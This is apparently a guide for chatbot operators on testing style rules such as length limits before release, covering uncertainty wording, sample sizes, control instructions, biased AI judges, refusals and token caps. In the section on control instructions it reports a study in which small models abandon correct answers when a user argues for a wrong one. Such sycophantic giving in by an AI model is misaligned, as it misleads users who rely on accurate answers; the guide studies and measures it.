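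Showing people that an AI is uncertain doesn't always lead them to check its answer. Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the AI was uncertain, and in one version they also highlighted text in green where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust, and people who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer. Words may prompt more checking than colours, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

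Where a chatbot expresses doubt also affects how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared expressions of doubt about single words, the links between statements and the whole answer. Marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more. Marking the links between statements reduced outside checking, such as internet searches. A warning about the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers.

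Labels can also raise trust without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), confidence labels and source labels scored highest on trust among the signals tested, though the differences were small. Across the experiment, people trusted right answers only slightly more than wrong ones, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The best place for a short warning is next to the uncertain part of the answer. "The last train is at 23:40. I'm not sure it runs on Sundays" takes 13 words and tells the reader what to check. An operator could ask for this with a rule such as:

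> State well-supported facts plainly. If part of the answer is uncertain, say in one short sentence which part and how the user can check it. Don't add a general warning to every answer.

This wording is untested, and it relies on the model to detect when its answers are uncertain. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, some services let the operator read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, and code can then choose the phrase based on that probability. The operator has to set the cut-offs between phrases using questions with known answers, or the code may add "I am sure" to answers that are right only 60% of the time.

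## Testing a style rule before release

Published experiments can show an operator that a style rule is risky, but not what it will do to a particular bot. The operator has to test that, using the kinds of questions whose answers the rule might make worse. Anthropic's first tests of Claude Code's length limit missed a loss that a broader set of tests later revealed.

### The aim and the questions

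The operator should first write down what the rule is for and how much harm is acceptable. "Make answers shorter" is a poor aim because useless one-word answers would meet it. An electricity supplier might write: "Most customers read our answers on a phone, so a typical answer should fit on one screen. The rule must not lower our score on any type of question by more than 3 percentage points." Setting the limit in advance stops the operator from judging the rule by whichever measure turns out best.

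Most of the questions should come from real conversations. But these may contain few of the questions that style rules tend to damage, so the operator should add some:

| Type | Example for an electricity supplier | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "When do you take my direct debit?" | The date is right |
| False premise | "How do I claim the £200 loyalty refund?" | The answer denies that the refund exists |
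| Multi-step task | "What's my final bill, given these two readings?" | The total is right |
| Needs a caveat | "Can I switch to another supplier today?" | The answer mentions the exit fee |
| Link request | "Where's the form for moving home?" | The link works and leads to the form |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20–50 tasks from real failures. That is enough early in development because changes at that stage often have large effects. The guide also recommends including cases where a behaviour should not occur. The supplier therefore needs some questions to which the exit fee is irrelevant. Otherwise, a bot that mentioned the fee in every answer would get full marks.

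### How many questions a test needs

The operator asks the bot each question with and without the rule, keeping the model, the settings and the rest of the prompt the same. The number of questions needed depends on the smallest loss the test should catch. Researchers usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power, so that a rule with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result and a rule that causes the chosen loss has an 80% chance.

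If each version gets its own questions, the number needed per version is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², using the values for 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 questions per version, and a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,940.

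Putting the same questions to both versions is much more efficient. A question that both versions pass, or both fail, says nothing about which version is better. What matters is q, the share of questions that one version passes and the other fails:

n = 7.85 × q ÷ d²

If the versions differ on 10% of the questions, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 870 questions instead of two sets of 2,940. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The operator won't know in advance how often the versions differ, but a trial with 100 questions gives a rough estimate. If they differ on 20% of the questions, the test needs about 1,740 questions.

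A small test can easily miss a 3-point loss. In a test of 100 questions with a q of 10%, the versions differ on about ten. A 3-point loss means six or seven of those ten answers got worse and three or four got better. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so the operator can't distinguish this loss from luck.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest loss that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 × √(q ÷ n). With a q of 10%, this threshold is 12.5 points for 50 questions, 8.9 for 100 and 6.3 for 200. A test can detect a smaller loss, but the chance is below 50% if the loss is less than about 70% of the threshold. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the threshold to judge which reported improvements in video question answering are informative.

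A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a rule is safe. To show that it is safe, the operator has to rule out any loss larger than the acceptable limit. If q is 10% and the rule really has no effect, this takes about 690 questions for a limit of 3 points and 1,550 for a limit of 2, according to the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026).

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one question about refunds add much less information than ten separate questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the margin of error on one reading test was about three times as large after accounting for groups of questions that shared a passage.

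Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier scores. The operator would then be testing a bot that behaves differently from the one customers use.

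### Control instructions

Adding a rule to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, and extra words can change a model's behaviour regardless of their meaning. To help separate the two effects, testers can also run the prompt with a control instruction in place of the rule. This is a sentence of about the same length that contains no request.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in SycEval, an existing test of sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. In one experiment, small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then argued for a wrong option with an invented reason. The objection either ended there or continued with a request for brevity ("Just give me the correct answer with a CONCISE response.") or a filler sentence ("I have been looking at this particular question again this evening.").

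After replying to the objection, the model had to choose a final option. The table shows how often it gave in on questions that it had first answered correctly:

| Model | Questions | No extra sentence | Filler | Concise | Concise minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 59.5% | 70.0% | 68.2% | −1.8 points (p = 0.41) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 43.3% | 44.5% | 37.0% | −7.5 points (p = 0.15) |
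| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.7% | −4.4 points (p = 0.026) |

Llama gave in 8.7 points more often with a request for brevity, but the filler sentence raised the rate even more, so the request itself may have done no harm. If the two sentences had the same effect, a difference of at least 1.8 points would still appear 41% of the time (p = 0.41). With only 38 questions, this doesn't prove that they did.

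The two Qwen models gave in less often when asked to be concise. Only Qwen3's result is significant by itself, and it is no longer significant after the paper's strictest correction for making 41 comparisons.

The filler may not be neutral either. A user who has been "looking at this particular question again" sounds as if they have thought about it carefully, which could make a model more likely to give in. If so, the comparison makes the concise instruction look better than it is. An operator testing "Answer in one or two sentences" should choose a blander control, such as "Customers reach you through our website".

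An instruction's position can also matter. In a separate experiment with open-ended questions, Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a concise answer from the user's objection to the original question. Llama then gave in to the objection 5.1 points less often. For Qwen3, the change was only 0.7 points, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points. All these instructions were in the user's messages, so an operator who plans to put a rule in the system prompt should test it there.

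A control is most useful when a rule does harm and the operator wants to know why. If the control does the same harm, rewording the request for brevity probably won't help. A control isn't essential for deciding whether to release a rule, because users will get the extra words along with the instruction.

### Mistakes in scoring

Accuracy, omissions, refusals, compliance with the rule and link validity need separate scores. Code can count words, detect Markdown and check links with a tool such as urlhealth. Compliance affects how to interpret the other scores. If the rule didn't shorten the answers, unchanged accuracy is not evidence about the effect of brevity.

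People or an AI judge have to score accuracy and omissions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges on 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer added padding but no new facts. The bias is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
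| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With Llama as the judge, a length limit could appear to make answers worse even if it removed only padding. Claude had a slight bias the other way. Four of the judges also strongly favoured Markdown, choosing the formatted version 73–97% of the time across 30 pairs of answers with the same content. Two human judges chose it 57% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

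A judge's errors largely cancel out if they affect both versions equally, as Gupta and colleagues point out about their own judge. Equal effects are less likely in a test of style rules, because the rules change the features that bias judges. Before judging, the operator can strip the Markdown from both answers, as Soumik recommends. Checking each answer against a list of required facts is also safer than asking which of two answers is better. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, letting it answer "Unknown", and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. The operator should make that comparison separately for answers with and without the rule.

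Refusals can make a rule look safer than it is. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives false answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives correct answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. They recommend reporting the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers. Operators should count "That refund doesn't exist" as a correct answer to a false-premise question, not as a refusal.

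The gap can be large. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, mainly because Llama declined to answer more often.

A hard token cap can make a short-answer rule look better than it is, because the cap cuts off more of the long answers. Suppose that finished answers are right 90% of the time and cut-off answers 30% of the time. If the cap cuts off 20% of answers without the rule and 2% with it, measured accuracy rises from 78% to 89%, even though the rule hasn't made the model any better at answering.

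Caps can affect far more answers than that. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that token caps cut off 65% of responses on one general knowledge test and 57% on a medical one, and recommends keeping the share below 5%. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a 512-token cap on school maths problems and found that 99.0% of finished responses were right, compared with 31.8% of cut-off ones. Harder problems probably also produced longer responses, so the cap may not account for the whole gap.

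### Testing three rules together

An operator who wants short answers, no Markdown and no links has three rules that can each be on or off, which makes eight versions of the prompt. This invented example shows how many answers name a source that the user could look up:

| Rules in the prompt | Answers that name a source |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Brief | 85% |
| No Markdown | 90% |
| No links | 80% |
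| Brief, no Markdown | 85% |
| Brief, no links | 45% |
| No Markdown, no links | 78% |
| All three | 44% |

Applied separately, the rules change the result by −5, 0 and −10 points. If these effects added up, all three rules together would give 75%. The actual figure is 44%, so the interaction (actual minus predicted) is −31 points. When the bot can't give a link, it can still name the page, but the length limit cuts those words too. The Markdown ban has almost no effect in any combination.

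In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) found that prompt instructions can interact. They asked OpenAI models to solve 164 programming problems under different combinations of output format, assigned role and urgency. GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% with none of these instructions. The separate effects of JSON output, an expert role and moderate urgency added up to a predicted score of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2% with all three combined, 12.2 percentage points below the prediction.

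The combination did only 0.6 points worse than the plain prompt, though the paper describes this as degradation. Combining the instructions removed the improvement that some of them had produced separately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed no consistent loss of this kind, so the result may not apply to other models.

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. The calculation subtracts three separate effects from the combined effect, all measured from the same baseline, so a baseline error counts twice. If GPT-4o mini's baseline was 3 points too low by chance, every three-way interaction Jadhav and colleagues calculated for it would look 6 points worse than it was.

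Running 870 questions through eight versions produces 6,960 answers. An operator who can't score that many can test five versions: one with no rules, one with all three, and three that each leave out a different rule. In the invented example, the operator would find that removing either the length limit or the link ban restores most of the sources.

### Reading the results

Suppose the electricity supplier tests the rule "Answer in one or two sentences" on 1,700 questions. All the figures in this table are invented:

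| Measure | Questions | Without the rule | With the rule | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers correct | 1,000 | 88% | 89% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
| False premises corrected | 200 | 80% | 70% | −10 (−16 to −4) |
| Needed caveat included | 200 | 90% | 72% | −18 (−24 to −12) |
| Multi-step tasks correct | 200 | 84% | 82% | −2 (−7 to +3) |
| Link requests met with the right working link | 100 | 95% | 94% | −1 (−5 to +3) |
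| Ordinary questions refused | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 (−0.5 to +1.3) |
| Ordinary answers of one or two sentences | 1,000 | 12% | 96% | +84 (+82 to +86) |

The supplier should not release this wording. The rule shortens answers and doesn't appear to harm ordinary ones, but it removes far too many caveats and corrections. The results for multi-step tasks and links are inconclusive because their intervals include losses of more than 3 points. The supplier needs to test more questions of both types before it can say that the rule meets its limit.

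An overall average would have hidden the problem. If 90% of customers' questions are ordinary, 5% need a caveat, 2% contain a false premise, 2% are multi-step tasks and 1% ask for a link, the average score falls by only about a quarter of a point. The supplier could still lose many customers' trust because its bot didn't mention exit fees.

The supplier could add "Always include any fee, deadline or condition that affects the customer, and correct any false assumption, even if this takes another sentence." It should test the new wording on fresh questions, because a rule written to fix particular failures will probably do better on those than on others. It should also allow for false alarms, because with seven independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a rule with no effect has about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result.

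### Release and retesting

After a rule passes, the operator can release it to a small, random group of users and compare them with a similar group on the old prompt. Live use reveals problems that test questions miss. For example, shorter answers may lead customers to send more follow-up messages or ask for a person more often, which could cancel the savings. Detecting a rise in complaints from 2% to 3% of conversations takes about 3,820 conversations in each group, or about eight days at 500 a day per group. Someone still has to read a sample of the answers, because complaints won't reveal every error. A customer who isn't told about an exit fee may not complain until the bill arrives.

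After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

A style rule should be retested with each new model, even if the prompt stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Claude Opus 4.8 sets the length of its answers based on its estimate of the task's complexity, and usually gives shorter answers to simple lookups. The retest should therefore include a version of the prompt without the rule, in case the rule is no longer necessary.
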